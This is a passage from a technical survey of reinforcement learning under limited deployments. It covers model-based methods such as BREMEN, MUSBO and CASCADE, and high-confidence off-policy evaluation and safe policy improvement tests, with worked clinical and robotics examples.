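4. It makes the clone its new candidate policy and lets it act in imagined trajectories. At every step it draws one of the five models at random to predict the next state.
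5. It improves the candidate in thousands of small updates. Each one uses 50,000 imagined transitions to raise the imagined reward, but may change the policy only slightly. This restriction is called a trust region.
6. It deploys the improved candidate in the next round.

Steps 2 to 5 took two or three hours on one graphics card.

The random draw in step 4 makes it harder for the policy to exploit one model's mistakes. Suppose one of five models wrongly predicts a reward of 10 for a jump, while the other four correctly predict 2. Training on the faulty model alone would favor the jump over an ordinary step worth 4. With random draws, the jump's predicted reward averages 3.6, so training favors the step. Matsushima and colleagues found that larger ensembles generally worked better, but ten models did no better than five. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its models share, and a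 shared mistake is likely if the batch contains nothing like the jump.

The learner knows which policy it deployed, so it could copy that policy directly instead of estimating it from the collected data by behavior cloning. Cloning lets the same algorithm work on old logs from an unknown policy, and Matsushima and colleagues tested BREMEN on such logs too.

BREMEN assumes a known reward function. Its models predict only states, and the learner calculates the reward from the predicted state and the action. This calculation is easy for a simulated robot rewarded for forward speed. A clinic would have to train another network to predict how much relief a patient will report, and that network's errors would add to those of the state models. Matsushima and colleagues regard learning the reward function as a simple extension.

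### Imagined and real returns

Training on imagined trajectories is worthwhile only if the policy then does well in reality. Matsushima and colleagues explain their design with an inequality that Janner and colleagues published in 2019. It applies to discounted problems with discount factor $\gamma$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy, $\hat J(\pi)$ its imagined return and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward in one step. Then

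$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\left[\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's error in the states that the data-gathering policy visits, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the candidate has moved from that policy. Both are differences in probability and range from 0 to 1. If the expression in brackets stays the same and the imagined return rises, the guaranteed real return rises by the same amount.

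The first denominator is squared because errors accumulate. With $\gamma=0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps. The imagined trajectory can go wrong at any step, and each mistake can affect about 100 later rewards. If the largest reward is 1, the highest possible return is 100. A model error of 0.001 then lowers the guaranteed return by about 20, and a policy change of 0.001 lowers it by about 40.

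Cloning and small updates both keep $\varepsilon_\pi$ down. The clone starts the candidate close to the policy that gathered the latest batch, and the trust region stops it from moving far in any one update. For an idealized version of BREMEN, Matsushima and colleagues prove a limit that amounts to

$$\varepsilon_\pi\ \le\ \sqrt{\kappa/2}+n\sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of updates, $\kappa$ measures how imperfect the clone is, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed per update. Both $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ and are 0 when the distributions are identical.

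For three of the four robots in the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.05, so each update raises the limit by up to 0.16. After seven updates the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible value of $\varepsilon_\pi$, so it no longer constrains $\varepsilon_\pi$. BREMEN makes at least 2,000 updates between deployments. The theorem explains why the two devices should help, but it does not guarantee anything about the policies that BREMEN deploys.

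Better evidence comes from Matsushima and colleagues' measurements of how far the candidate drifted from the last deployed policy. It drifted less with BREMEN than with variants that replaced the cloned start with a penalty for deviating from the old policy. In a similar test on a fixed dataset, the cloned start also tended to keep the models' prediction errors from growing as the policy changed.

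### Five to ten deployments on simulated robots

The main experiments used four simulated robots: the four-legged Ant, the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the one-legged Hopper. BREMEN had five deployments for Ant and HalfCheetah and ten for the other two. Each deployment collected either 100,000 or 200,000 steps. An Ant or HalfCheetah trajectory always lasts 1,000 steps, so a 200,000-step batch for either robot held 200 trajectories. Matsushima and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds.

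Matsushima and colleagues gave the same deployments and batch sizes to four other algorithms. Two were the online methods SAC and ME-TRPO. The other two were the offline methods BCQ and BRAC, which they reran after each deployment. Fujimoto and colleagues had designed BCQ to avoid extrapolation error by choosing only actions close to those in the data, while BRAC penalizes a policy for deviating from the data. All four often made hardly any progress, even though Matsushima and colleagues had searched for a good number of updates between deployments for SAC, BCQ and BRAC. BREMEN learned successful policies on all four robots and even did better than ME-TRPO with 500 deployments.

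Unrestricted SAC needed far less data than BREMEN, but it changed its policy after every step, so it used 100,000 to 500,000 deployments. BREMEN's final policies were also sometimes worse than SAC's.

A second set of experiments allowed no new deployments at all. Each method learned from one fixed dataset, which a partly trained SAC policy had gathered. The average scores on HalfCheetah were:

| Method | 1,000,000 transitions | 50,000 transitions |
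|---|---|---|
| Policy that gathered the data | 4,126 | 4,138 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 4,281 | 4,230 |
| BCQ | 5,783 | 1,319 |
| BRAC, better of two variants | 7,320 | −590 |
| ME-TRPO, offline | 1,804 | −73 |
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 5,823 |

With the small dataset, only BREMEN clearly improved on the policy that had gathered the data. This result matters when deployments are few, because the learner's first batches are small compared with the million transitions researchers usually use to tune offline methods. ME-TRPO also uses an ensemble and small updates, but it does not start from a clone of the policy that gathered the data, so much of BREMEN's advantage over it probably comes from cloning.

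BREMEN's results were strongest on HalfCheetah. On Ant with 50,000 transitions, BREMEN scored 1,347, BCQ 1,329 and cloning alone 1,270, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Walker2d with a million transitions, the better variant of BRAC scored slightly higher than BREMEN. When Matsushima and colleagues added noise to the Walker2d data, BRAC scored 3,330 and BREMEN 1,710 in one test. They suggest that BREMEN may have done worse on this robot because its models' prediction errors were relatively large there.

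Another test used a million transitions from a completely random policy, much like the first batch in the deployment loop. BREMEN reached 3,627 on HalfCheetah from these data alone. On Hopper and Walker2d, no method scored above 321, while partly trained policies score over 1,000. A Hopper or Walker2d trajectory ends when the robot falls, so a random policy collects little data on walking. HalfCheetah trajectories do not end early. This difficulty, which the combination lock also poses, helps explain why the robots that can fall got ten deployments and the others five.

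### What frequent updates are worth

SAC may need far fewer policy changes than it makes. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six simulated robots, 56 Atari video games and a simulator of sepsis treatment. The learner trains a policy continuously but acts with an older copy, which it replaces according to various rules.

The simplest rule replaces the deployed policy every 1,000 steps. With this rule, SAC kept at least 80% of its usual reward on all six robots while changing policies a thousandth as often. A more elaborate rule compares how the old and new networks represent the same states internally and switches to the new network when the representations differ enough. On the robots, this rule's score corresponds to about 1/3,600 of the usual number of policy changes.

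The rules based on theory did worse. One switches policies when the amount of data on some state-action pair has doubled, and another when the smallest eigenvalue of the coverage matrix has doubled. Each either made more changes on the robots than the fixed schedule or lost more reward. Xu, Liang and colleagues had no good features for building the matrix, so they used random ones, which may partly explain the failure.

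If the policy changes every 1,000 steps, a run of a million steps still takes 1,000 deployments, compared with BREMEN's ten. Xu, Liang and colleagues note that BREMEN reaches substantially lower rewards than unrestricted SAC, even with about ten times as much data. Most of SAC's policy changes are unnecessary, but cutting deployments from 1,000 to ten has so far meant accepting a worse policy or gathering much more data.

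### Seeking what the models predict badly

BREMEN deploys the policy that earned the most reward in its imagined trajectories and adds a little random noise to each action. It does not explore deliberately. This is often enough on the four robots, because forward speed earns a reward at every step, which guides the learner toward faster gaits. In the combination lock, where only the complete combination earns a reward, such a learner would have no reward to guide its choice of actions.

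*MUSBO* (Su, Lee and colleagues, 2021) adds exploration to the same loop. While gathering data, it favors actions whose outcomes its models predict with high uncertainty, because these are the most informative. But while training on imagined trajectories, it gives little weight to what happens after such actions, because the imagined outcome is unreliable.

To estimate the uncertainty, MUSBO trains a second ensemble, separate from the models that generate the imagined trajectories, so that errors in one are less likely to carry over to the other. It draws two members of this ensemble at random and compares their predictions $\hat s'_1$ and $\hat s'_2$ of the next state. The weight for that step is

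$$U(s,a)=\exp\big(-\alpha\,\|\hat s'_1-\hat s'_2\|_1\big),$$

where the norm adds up the differences in all the state's coordinates, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the discount is. With $\alpha=1$, a total difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.90, and a difference of 3 gives 0.05. MUSBO multiplies each step's contribution to the policy update by this weight. It keeps BREMEN's small updates, and it starts them from the policy that gathered the last batch.

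Su, Lee and colleagues support the discount with a lower bound on the real return. If the imagined return is 50 and model errors can lower it by at most 10, the real return is at least 40, or 0.8 times the imagined return. The true factor depends on the real environment, which is unknown, so the learner uses the disagreement between two networks as a proxy. The argument requires that the imagined return is positive and larger than the possible error, and that small differences between states have only a limited effect on value.

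The MUSBO experiments followed BREMEN's protocol with smaller batches. Ant, HalfCheetah and its variant Cheetah-Run had five deployments of 100,000 steps each, while Walker2d and Hopper had ten of 50,000. A second round of experiments halved these batches. In Cheetah-Run, MUSBO reached 550 points by its second deployment, while BREMEN and the offline method MOPO took four or five. On Hopper with the larger batches, only MUSBO learned anything useful. With the halved batches, MUSBO was ahead on Hopper only around the eighth and ninth deployments.

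Su and colleagues ran BREMEN with its original settings, which Matsushima and colleagues had chosen in tests with batches of 200,000 steps. Those settings may not suit batches of 25,000 or 50,000 steps, so the comparison on Hopper and Walker2d may disadvantage BREMEN more than the one on Ant and HalfCheetah.

They also measured how new each batch was in Cheetah-Run by computing the cosine distance between its states and those in all earlier batches. A larger number means newer data:

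| Deployment | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSBO | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.945 | 0.941 |
| BREMEN | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.891 | 0.858 |

BREMEN's later batches repeat more of the data it has already collected. When Su and colleagues tested the two parts of MUSBO separately over five deployments, seeking uncertain actions improved the models' accuracy more, but discounting uncertain steps during training raised the reward more. Combining the two did best on both measures. Better data therefore help only if the training that follows can make use of them.

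### Why ten copies of one explorer waste a batch

MUSBO deploys one policy at a time, but several policies could share a large batch. Suppose a fleet of ten robots explores a building with two unknown rooms, and the nearer room is expected to yield slightly more information. If each robot independently plans its most informative route, all ten go to the nearer room. In a deterministic world with deterministic policies, they all record the same data. With some randomness, repeated visits make the estimates for that room more precise, but the fleet collects no data on the second room. An online learner avoids this because, after its first visit, it expects less new information from the nearer room. A fixed policy cannot be updated in this way until the next deployment.

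*Learning General World Models in a Handful of Reward-Free Deployments* (Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) introduces CASCADE, which trains a population of explorers to gather different data without rewards. CASCADE deploys them together as a policy mixture, which counts as one deployment. Once someone specifies a task, the learner labels its existing data with the task's rewards, trains a network to predict them, and trains a policy for the task entirely in its learned world model.

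The ideal population of explorers maximizes the mutual information between its trajectories and the unknown environment, which is how much the combined data are expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about which model is right. A trajectory that repeats another therefore adds little or nothing. Finding the best population all at once is hard, but choosing explorers one at a time, each adding as much information as possible to those already chosen, achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the maximum.

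For neural networks even this is too difficult to compute, so CASCADE uses an approximation. Explorer $i$ maximizes

$$\rho\cdot\text{Diversity}\big(\pi_i\mid\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{i-1}\big)+(1-\rho)\cdot\text{Information}(\pi_i),$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The second term adds up how much an ensemble disagrees about the next state at each step of the explorer's imagined trajectories. The first compares the ends of these trajectories with those of the earlier explorers and averages the squared distances. CASCADE works with a compressed internal state in place of the image, and because that state carries a memory of earlier steps, its final value serves as a summary of the whole trajectory. The 63% guarantee doesn't carry over to the approximation.

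CASCADE trains all the explorers in parallel, so with enough hardware a population takes about as long as a single explorer.

Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues also analyze a tabular version of the method. The learner gives each state and action a bonus of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits. After planning the first explorer, it runs that explorer in the model and counts the imagined visits as real ones. If a room has four real visits and the first explorer adds 96 imagined ones, the bonus there falls from 0.5 to 0.1 before either explorer is deployed. This makes a second room relatively more rewarding for the next explorer. For one family of problems shaped like binary trees, they prove that this method needs no more rounds of deployment than running one policy repeatedly in each round, and no fewer than a learner that can update after every trajectory.

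### Exploring without rewards in games and simulators

Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared CASCADE with three alternatives: random exploration; Plan2Explore, which trained a single explorer to seek disagreement; and a population of Plan2Explore agents trained independently from different random starting points, with no diversity term. All the methods used the same kind of world model and learned from images.

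| Environment | Deployments | Steps in each | Later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, two sets of mazes | 5 | 200,000 | Reach a goal |
| Four Atari games | 15 | 200,000 | Score points |
| Crafter, a simple version of Minecraft | 20 | 50,000 | None, the test counts skills found |
| Walker, a simulated two-legged robot | 14 after an initial dataset | 200,000 | Stand, walk, run or flip |

In the mazes, CASCADE's explorers visited the most states. In the harder mazes, which had several connected rooms, they found the goal almost twice as often as any other method, and policies trained afterwards in the model succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Random exploration also covered a large share of the states but rarely reached a goal, and policies trained on its data never succeeded. State coverage alone is therefore an unreliable measure, because a batch can contain most of the states in a maze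 but too few complete routes through it.

In the Atari games, the policies trained later also scored highest when CASCADE had collected the data. The order of the other three methods changed from game to game, and random exploration sometimes came second. Recorded routes from Montezuma's Revenge show that six of the ten independently trained explorers moved through the first room in nearly the same way, so their data overlapped despite their different starting points. CASCADE's explorers together covered more of the room.

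In the game Crafter, Plan2Explore scored 2.1 when it could update its policy continually, and less when it had only 20 deployments. Under the same limit, CASCADE recovered most of the difference and found 16 of the game's 22 skills, including how to make a stone pickaxe. On the walker, CASCADE led after one deployment and at the end, the independent population came second, and a single Plan2Explore agent did poorly.

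The policies were still far from optimal on the walker, and Xu, Parker-Holder and colleagues call the absolute level of performance the main weakness. The diversity term also needs a suitable weight $\rho$, which ranged in their experiments from 0.1 in one set of mazes to 0.8 in Montezuma's Revenge. If a review board has to approve every explorer, the Atari schedule with ten explorers requires 150 reviews.

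### Later work

A bound from 2023 helps to explain why seeking disagreement can prepare a learner for tasks it doesn't know yet. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, consider the explorer that meets the largest possible average model error. If even this explorer meets little error, no other policy can meet more, whatever its task. They prove that the best policy in the model then falls short of the best real policy, for any reward between 0 and 1, by at most

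$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times(\text{the explorer's average model error}).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 39,600. The shortfall can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the average error is below about 0.0025. The bound also assumes that the learner can find this worst-case explorer, but the true error is unknown and ensemble disagreement only estimates it. Rigter and colleagues use the result to choose which of many environments to gather the next trajectory in, and they don't limit the number of deployments.

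Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, combine caution like BREMEN's with diversity like CASCADE's for industrial control. After each batch, they train several policies in a learned model, keep them close to the data for safety, and deploy them all. They train one policy only for reward and safety, not diversity, so the operator always has a policy for normal operation while the others explore.

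They also measure diversity by the distance between the two most similar policies, because an average distance can be large even if only one policy is unusual and all the others are alike. CASCADE averages squared distances, which could cause a related problem. Suppose trajectories can end anywhere on a line from 0 to 10, and the first two explorers end at 0 and 10. A third that ends at 5 has an average squared distance of 25 from the others, while one that repeats either end has 50. The diversity term alone would therefore favour a duplicate, and only the information term could lead the third explorer to the middle. Using the smallest distance would favour the middle, where it is 5, over either end, where it is 0. This may matter less in practice, because trajectories in a game differ in many more ways than points on a line.

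Other studies kept the few large batches but changed how the learner trains between them. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed by combining a limit on policy change with annotations from a teacher. Dong and colleagues compared ways for robots to learn from batches they had gathered themselves. Methods that imitated the data, or only its successful parts, often stopped improving early, while methods that estimated the value of each action and used it to guide the policy did much better. Neither approach needs a model of the environment, so both suit tasks such as handling objects, where the next camera image is hard to predict.

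### How failure appears

The learner can detect one kind of failure by comparing the return its models predicted for a policy with the return the policy actually achieved. Suppose the models predict 5,000 for a robot's third policy and it achieves 4,800, then they predict 7,000 for the fourth and it achieves 3,000. The fourth policy has found actions that work only in the models. More training on the same data would probably have raised the predicted return further and lowered the actual one. The data from the fourth deployment includes these mistakes, so the retrained models can correct them. BREMEN's weakness here is that it always clones the latest policy. After the fourth deployment, it would start again from the policy that achieved 3,000, even though it still has the data to clone the better one.

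Warning signs before a deployment include an unusually large change from the last policy and wide disagreement within the ensemble along the candidate's imagined trajectories. Testing the models on transitions withheld from training is less informative, because those transitions come from the old policies and the harmful errors occur in states that only the candidate reaches. The models may also be wrong when they agree, since networks trained on data with the same gaps can make the same errors.

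A learner can also fail by gathering batches that keep covering the same states. The real return then stops rising, while the models appear to improve because the new data is familiar. A drop in the distance between new and old states, which Su and colleagues measured, can reveal this, though some decline is normal because a near-optimal policy should revisit good states. If the return is still poor and the new batch looks like the old ones, the learner needs a different exploration policy more than a larger batch. With a population of explorers, the operator can also run them in the model before deployment and check whether their trajectories end in different places.

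Correcting either failure usually means changing a setting, and choosing the new setting can take more deployments than running the method itself. Matsushima and colleagues tried several imagined trajectory lengths, update sizes, numbers of updates and noise levels. Testing one setting in the deployment loop takes a complete run of five or ten deployments. Runs in a simulator use no real deployments, but a clinic that compared just three settings this way, with ten deployments each, would use 30 deployments to tune a method meant to learn in ten.

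## Testing a candidate policy before it is deployed

Comparing a policy's predicted and real returns reveals a bad policy only after it has treated a whole group of patients, so an operator wants evidence about a candidate before deploying it. Off-policy evaluation provides some evidence by using data that other policies gathered to estimate the candidate's return.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds a pass-or-fail test on such estimates. The operator sets an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%, and a value that the new policy must reach, usually that of the baseline policy (the one now in use). The method either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The probability that it returns a policy below the required value is at most $\delta$.

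### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

The method has five steps:

1. The operator splits the trajectories into a fifth for choosing and four fifths for testing.
2. On the smaller part, the learner searches for a single candidate.
3. On the larger part, it estimates the candidate's value by importance weighting.
4. It computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the candidate's true value exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
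5. If the bound reaches the baseline's value, the operator deploys the candidate. Otherwise the baseline stays.

The split keeps the chance of accepting a bad policy from growing with the number of policies compared. If the learner tests two bad policies on the same data and accepts either one that passes, its chance of a mistake can be as high as $2\delta$, and a real search compares far more than two. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, simulated a case in which no alternative was better than the baseline. A learner that switched to the policy with the highest estimate chose a policy worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time.

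Importance weighting corrects for the fact that another policy gathered the data. If $\mu$ is that policy, $\pi$ the candidate and $R$ the return of a trajectory, the weighted return is

$$R\cdot\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

Suppose the clinic tossed a coin at each of its three stages to decide whether a patient got the full course. About one patient in eight then got the full course all three times. To estimate how well the policy "always the full course" would do, the clinic weights these patients' outcomes by $2^3=8$ and everyone else's by 0, which makes the estimate right on average.

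This works only if $\mu$ sometimes took the actions that the candidate would take. If it never did, the estimate leaves out the returns those actions would have produced. Thomas and colleagues note that this makes the estimate too low when returns can't be negative, so the error favours keeping the baseline.

### A candidate that passes and fails

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 test trajectories with returns between 0 and 1. The candidate's estimated value is 0.62, and the clinic knows that the baseline earns 0.60. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

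$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat J(\pi)$ is the estimate, $n$ the number of trajectories and $b$ the largest value that one weighted return could take. At 95% confidence the square root is 0.0122. If the clinic ignores the weights, $b$ is 1, the lower bound is 0.608 and the candidate passes. But this is correct only if the candidate itself gathered the data. If weighted returns can reach 10, the bound is 0.498 and the candidate fails, although its estimate is still 0.62.

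The number of trajectories needed grows with the square of $b$. To confirm a gain of 0.02, the clinic needs about 3,700 when $b=1$ and about 374,000 when $b=10$.

The example also assumes that the clinic knows the baseline's value exactly. Cho and colleagues criticize the 2015 method for making this assumption, because in practice the baseline's value is an estimate with its own error. They test the difference between the two policies instead.

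### How the weights grow

Long trajectories make the problem much worse, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the candidate chooses one of them with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 for that action and 0.8 for the other. Over 50 steps, the largest possible weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. The lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is then 111 below an estimate that lies between 0 and 1.

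Such a trajectory has about one chance in $10^{15}$ of occurring, so the inequality allows for a case that the clinic will almost certainly never see. The typical loss of information is smaller. The average squared weight is $1.04^{50}$, or about 7.1, so by the usual approximation 10,000 old trajectories give about as much information as 1,400 from the candidate policy.

A companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), compared the largest possible weighted return with typical ones on mountain car, a simulated task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 100,000 trajectories of at most 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, while the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on the mean.

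The paper's remedy is to cap every weighted return at a value $c$. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the average capped return is also a lower bound on the original average. The learner uses a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound, which takes into account the spread of the returns as well as their range. For mountain car, the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

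### Tighter tests and their assumptions

The capped bound's guarantee holds for any sample size, but the bound needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues compared it with two approximate tests. One, Student's t-test, assumes that the average weighted return roughly follows a normal distribution, and it uses the observed spread of the weighted returns instead of their largest possible value. In the clinic's example, if the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1, the lower bound is 0.604 and the candidate passes. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the bound drops to 0.595 and the candidate fails.

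The bootstrap resamples the data many times, here 2,000, and sets the bound from the variation among the resampled averages. It assumes that the sample resembles the distribution it came from. On artificial data with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns, the capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and close to 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

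On mountain car, the capped bound needed 900 trajectories before it approved a better policy, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50. With 5,000, all three tests led to an optimal policy. Over repeated rounds of improvement on this task, the tests approved a bad policy less than 0.6% of the time. They made no such errors on a small grid world or on a simulator of online advertising. These results suggest that the approximations are reasonable, though they come from only three tasks.

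Another way to reduce the spread is to use a model-based estimate, which comes from training a model of the environment on the old data and running the candidate policy in it. This estimate varies little because it doesn't involve multiplying weights, but it inherits the model's errors. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) applies the bootstrap to learned models because weighted returns can require more data than is usually available in robotics. A learner that trained its candidate in one model should test it in another, though both models may have the same errors where the data have gaps.

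For a single decision, a doubly robust estimate takes a model's prediction for the candidate's action and adds the weighted error of that prediction. Suppose one patient in five had the treatment that the candidate recommends, the treatment brings a return of 0.7, and the model predicts 0.6. Plain weighting gives 3.5 for that patient and 0 for the other four. The doubly robust estimate gives $0.6+5\times0.1=1.1$ for that patient and 0.6 for the others. Both sets of values average 0.7, but the doubly robust values vary far less. Brunskill (2019) explains the name in *Lecture 15*: the estimate is right on average if the action probabilities are correct, even with a bad model, and a good model keeps the error low when those probabilities are unknown.

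| Method | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Known action probabilities and a known largest weighted return | Useless when weights can be large |
| Capped bound | Known action probabilities, returns of at least 0 | Needs much data |
| t-test | A nearly normal average | Error rate can exceed $\delta$ |
| Bootstrap | A sample that resembles its source | Error rate can exceed $\delta$ |
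| Doubly robust estimate | Correct action probabilities or a good model | Still noisy if weights are large |
| Model-based estimate | An accurate model wherever the candidate goes | A wrong model gives a wrong answer with little visible noise |

### Testing several candidates at once

A fifth of the data is often too little to pick the best candidate reliably, and testing a single bad choice wastes the other four fifths. Cho and colleagues therefore test several candidates. They study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, so the policies differ only in their cutoffs. A new cutoff changes the treatment only of people whose scores lie between it and the old one, so only they contribute to the estimated difference.

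The simplest correction for five candidates divides the error rate by five. For a test based on the normal distribution, the lower bound is then 2.33 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.64. But two neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates tend to be wrong together, and testing the second adds little to the total error rate. Cho and colleagues simulate these correlated errors and choose the smallest margin that keeps the total error rate within its limit. For five candidates, this margin is between 1.64 and about 2.32 standard errors, depending on how similar the candidates are.

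They compared their method with the 2015 tests, adapted to measure differences between policies. The data came from simulations and from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. In the experiment, the score was a person's age and the outcome was having a job within six months. At an error rate of 5%, new cutoffs passed their own tests more than twice as often as the t-test in two simulations, and about 50% more often on the job data. No cutoff passed a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, although at least half were better than the baseline.

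Much of this gain came from the doubly robust estimate, since a variant that used the same estimate but tested only one cutoff also achieved much of it. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only loosely related to who benefits. In the simulations, the estimate also used a model of the correct form, which a real operator can't count on. The gain was smaller on the job data, where the estimate didn't have this advantage.

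### One error allowance for the whole run

An operator who improves a policy repeatedly has to limit the risk over the whole run. Thomas and colleagues repeat their test in a loop called Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with the baseline, and deploys the one with the highest estimated performance. It adds a fifth of each new batch of data to the set used to choose candidates and the rest to the set used to test them. When a candidate passes the test and its estimated performance is higher than that of every approved policy, the loop adds it to the list and empties the test set.

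Each test has an error rate of at most $\delta$. The 2015 paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper limit on the risk of at least one mistake in $k$ rounds, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$. The risk over five tests at 5% each can therefore be as high as 25%. To keep the total at or below 5%, the clinic can run each test at 1%. In the worked example without weights, this lowers the lower bound from 0.608 to 0.605, and the candidate still passes.

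Here $k$ is the number of tests, including failed ones. A clinic that runs ten tests and changes its policy twice has to divide the error rate by ten. This is easy to overlook when software runs the tests. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, correctly divide the error rate among several safety requirements. But if a candidate fails, their procedure trains it further and tests it again on the same data, up to a fixed number of times, without correcting for the repeats. With 20 attempts at 5% each, the risks add up to 100%, so the simple bound guarantees nothing. Also dividing the error rate by the number of attempts would fix this.

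Reusing test data across deployments causes a subtler problem. The old test data influenced which policy gathered the next batch, and that batch influences the choice of the next candidate. The candidate therefore depends indirectly on the old test data, which can bias a test that uses it. Daedalus avoids this by emptying the test set, but it gives up a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that keeps all the data, because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of larger test sets to outweigh it. Their low error rates come from this variant, which has a strict guarantee only with the capped bound and only until the first change of policy.

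### A few large changes or many small ones

With fewer deployments, the correction for multiple tests is smaller, but the main benefit is that each test has more data. Suppose the operator has 50,000 trajectories to use for testing. Five tests get 10,000 each, while 500 tests get 100 each, with a hundredth of the error rate allowed per test. Ignoring the importance weights, the lower bound is 0.015 below the estimate with five tests and 0.21 below it with 500.

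On the other hand, a learner with few deployments has to change more each time, and larger changes mean larger weights. Take again a policy that should move from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6 for one action over 50 steps. In a single change, the largest weight is 9,100. If the learner spreads the change over five deployments and each raises the probability by the same factor, the largest weight in each test is the fifth root of 9,100, or 6.2. With a total error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

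| Changes of policy | Trajectories per test | Largest weight | Margin below the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9,100 | 50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6.2 | 0.094 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 1.6 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.22 |

The best number in this example is in the middle. The other bounds would give a different number, probably a lower one, because they are less sensitive to rare large weights. Small steps also bring small gains, so if each new policy has to beat the one before it, twenty steps require proving twenty tiny improvements. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by comparing every candidate with the original baseline. An approved policy can then be worse than the previous one, as long as it is no worse than the baseline.

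The test also restricts exploration, because a policy chosen for the information it would bring may well earn less than the baseline.

### Candidates that stay close to the baseline

A learner is more likely to pass the test if it proposes a policy that the data can support. In the 2015 method, the learner predicts the bound that each policy would get on the test set and favors policies that it expects to pass. It can also blend the candidate with the baseline at every step. If the two are blended equally, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 has a blended probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The ratio of the new probability to the baseline's is then at most 1.75, instead of 2.5 without blending. The learner picks the proportions by repeatedly splitting the data reserved for choosing a candidate. On mountain car, this reduced the number of trajectories the capped bound needed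 from 900 to 400.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes such tests at the software company Adobe. Two banks wanted to choose which offer to show each visitor to their websites. Each new visitor was assigned to either a random strategy or a targeted one for the rest of the campaign. One campaign had 7 offers and about 200,000 visits, 20,000 of them under the random strategy. The other had 12 offers and 4 million visits, 250,000 of them under the random strategy. The researchers trained on the targeted data and kept the random data for checking. They used one part of the random data to compare versions during training and the other part only for the final bound.

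The candidates showed their preferred offer 90% of the time and another offer otherwise. If the random strategy showed the 12 offers equally often, the largest importance ratio was 10.8 for one visit and about 117 for two. Only about 5% of visits came from returning users, which kept most trajectories short. Making a candidate more random makes its value easier to estimate, but the estimate then applies to a weaker policy. For a fair comparison, both policies need the same amount of randomness.

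A learner can also depart from the baseline only where it has good reason to. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, do this for a single choice between two treatments:

1. The learner finds the policy that looks best on half of the training data.
2. It collects all other policies whose estimated values are nearly as good.
3. For each of these, it makes a version that abstains for every person on whom the policy and the apparent best disagree.
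4. It picks the best abstaining version on the other half, giving a small bonus for each abstention.
5. People for whom this version abstains get the baseline's treatment, and the resulting policy goes to the safety test.

Abstaining helps because patients who keep their old treatment add no noise to the estimated difference. Suppose a new treatment gains 0.2 for a tenth of 10,000 patients and makes no difference to the rest, and the estimate for each patient whose treatment changes has a standard deviation of 1. Giving the new treatment to everyone gains 0.02 on average, with a standard error of 0.01. At an error rate of 1%, the lower bound on the gain is −0.003. Giving it only to the tenth who benefit produces the same average gain, but the standard error falls to about 0.003 and the lower bound rises to 0.013.

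Sawarni and colleagues tried five sizes of bonus, divided the error rate by five and accepted the first version that passed. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the rate of mistakes stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more people, their method found improvements more often than the 2015 tests and gained more. It did worse than testing the policy with the highest estimate when there were 500 people or fewer.

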